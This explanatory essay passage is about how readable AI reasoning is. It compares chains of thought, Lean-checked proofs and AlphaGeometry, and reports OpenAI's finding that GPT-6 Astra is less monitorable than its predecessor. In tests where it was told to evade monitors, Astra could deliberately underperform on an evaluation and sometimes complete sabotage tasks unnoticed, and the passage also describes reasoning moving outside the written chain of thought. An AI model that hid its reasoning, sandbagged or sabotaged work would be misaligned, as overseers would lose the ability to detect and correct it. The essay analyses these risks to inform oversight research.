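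The words in a model's reasoning come from human text, but RL can change how the model uses them. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 models describes R1-Zero, which was trained with RL directly after pretraining, without fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning. Its rewards depended on the final answer and basic formatting, so readable reasoning earned no extra reward. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss in performance.

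Pretraining on human text doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. R1-Zero was pretrained on an enormous amount of it, yet its reasoning was hard to read. Its developers could still improve the reasoning because it was already in words, whereas a network trained only on geometry produces no verbal reasoning to improve.

Omissions in a clearly written chain of thought are harder to notice than language mixing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without the monitors noticing. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"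 has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the overall decline "substantial".

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so they show its ability to do so more than its inclination. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks successful evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

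The two findings are hard to combine. If Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and a monitor caught 80% of them, the monitor would flag 80 tasks. It would flag 40 of Astra's if Astra misbehaved half as often and the monitor were just as effective, but also if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught only 40%. A fall in the number of flags is therefore weaker evidence of better behavior when a company can rely less on its monitors. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including tests of whether it stays within its authorized scope.

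Future models may do more of their reasoning outside the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

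A general model could therefore lose the readability advantage it gets from human text. That would make it more like AlphaProof, whose developers can see which tactics it tried and how promising it rated each one, but get no written explanation.

### A checked proof and an understood system

Anyone can confirm that 47 × 53 = 2,491 without knowing how a computer found the factors, and the answer is just as reliable if the program was badly written or its author was dishonest. Lean makes the same kind of check possible for theorems. Once its kernel accepts a proof of the right statement, nobody needs to trust the prover, understand its network or know what data it was trained on.

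Lean's check of a proof covers only that proof. It doesn't show why the prover chose this argument, whether it found a simpler one, or how it would behave on a task that Lean can't check. A chain of thought is weaker evidence for a theorem than a checked proof, because a clear and convincing passage can contain a mistake. But it may give some information about the prover, which a proof doesn't.

| | Is the result correct? | Can people follow the argument? | What does it reveal about the system? |
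|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's proof | The engine that wrote it also checks it, and a person can check it again | Usually, with patience | Very little about why the network proposed a point |
| Lean proof | The kernel checks it | If it is short and cites familiar theorems | Very little |
| Chain of thought | No reliable automatic check | Often, if it stays in one human language | Sometimes a good deal, but the model may leave things out |

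How much the last column matters depends on the job. A mathematician who uses AlphaGeometry for olympiad problems loses little by not understanding its network, because a bad proposal can only waste time. A company that lets a general model run its own experiments needs to know much more about the model's aims, which its Lean proofs wouldn't reveal. Developers could easily make the mistake of trusting a model with other work because its mathematics has always passed the check.

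OpenAI concludes from Astra's results that researchers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. These could include examining the network's internal activity and testing its behaviour in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. With general models, developers could use these methods alongside the chain of thought. If someone trained a powerful prover only on engine-generated data and gave it wider tasks, its developers would have to rely on these methods from the start, and the concepts they found inside the network might not match any that people have named.
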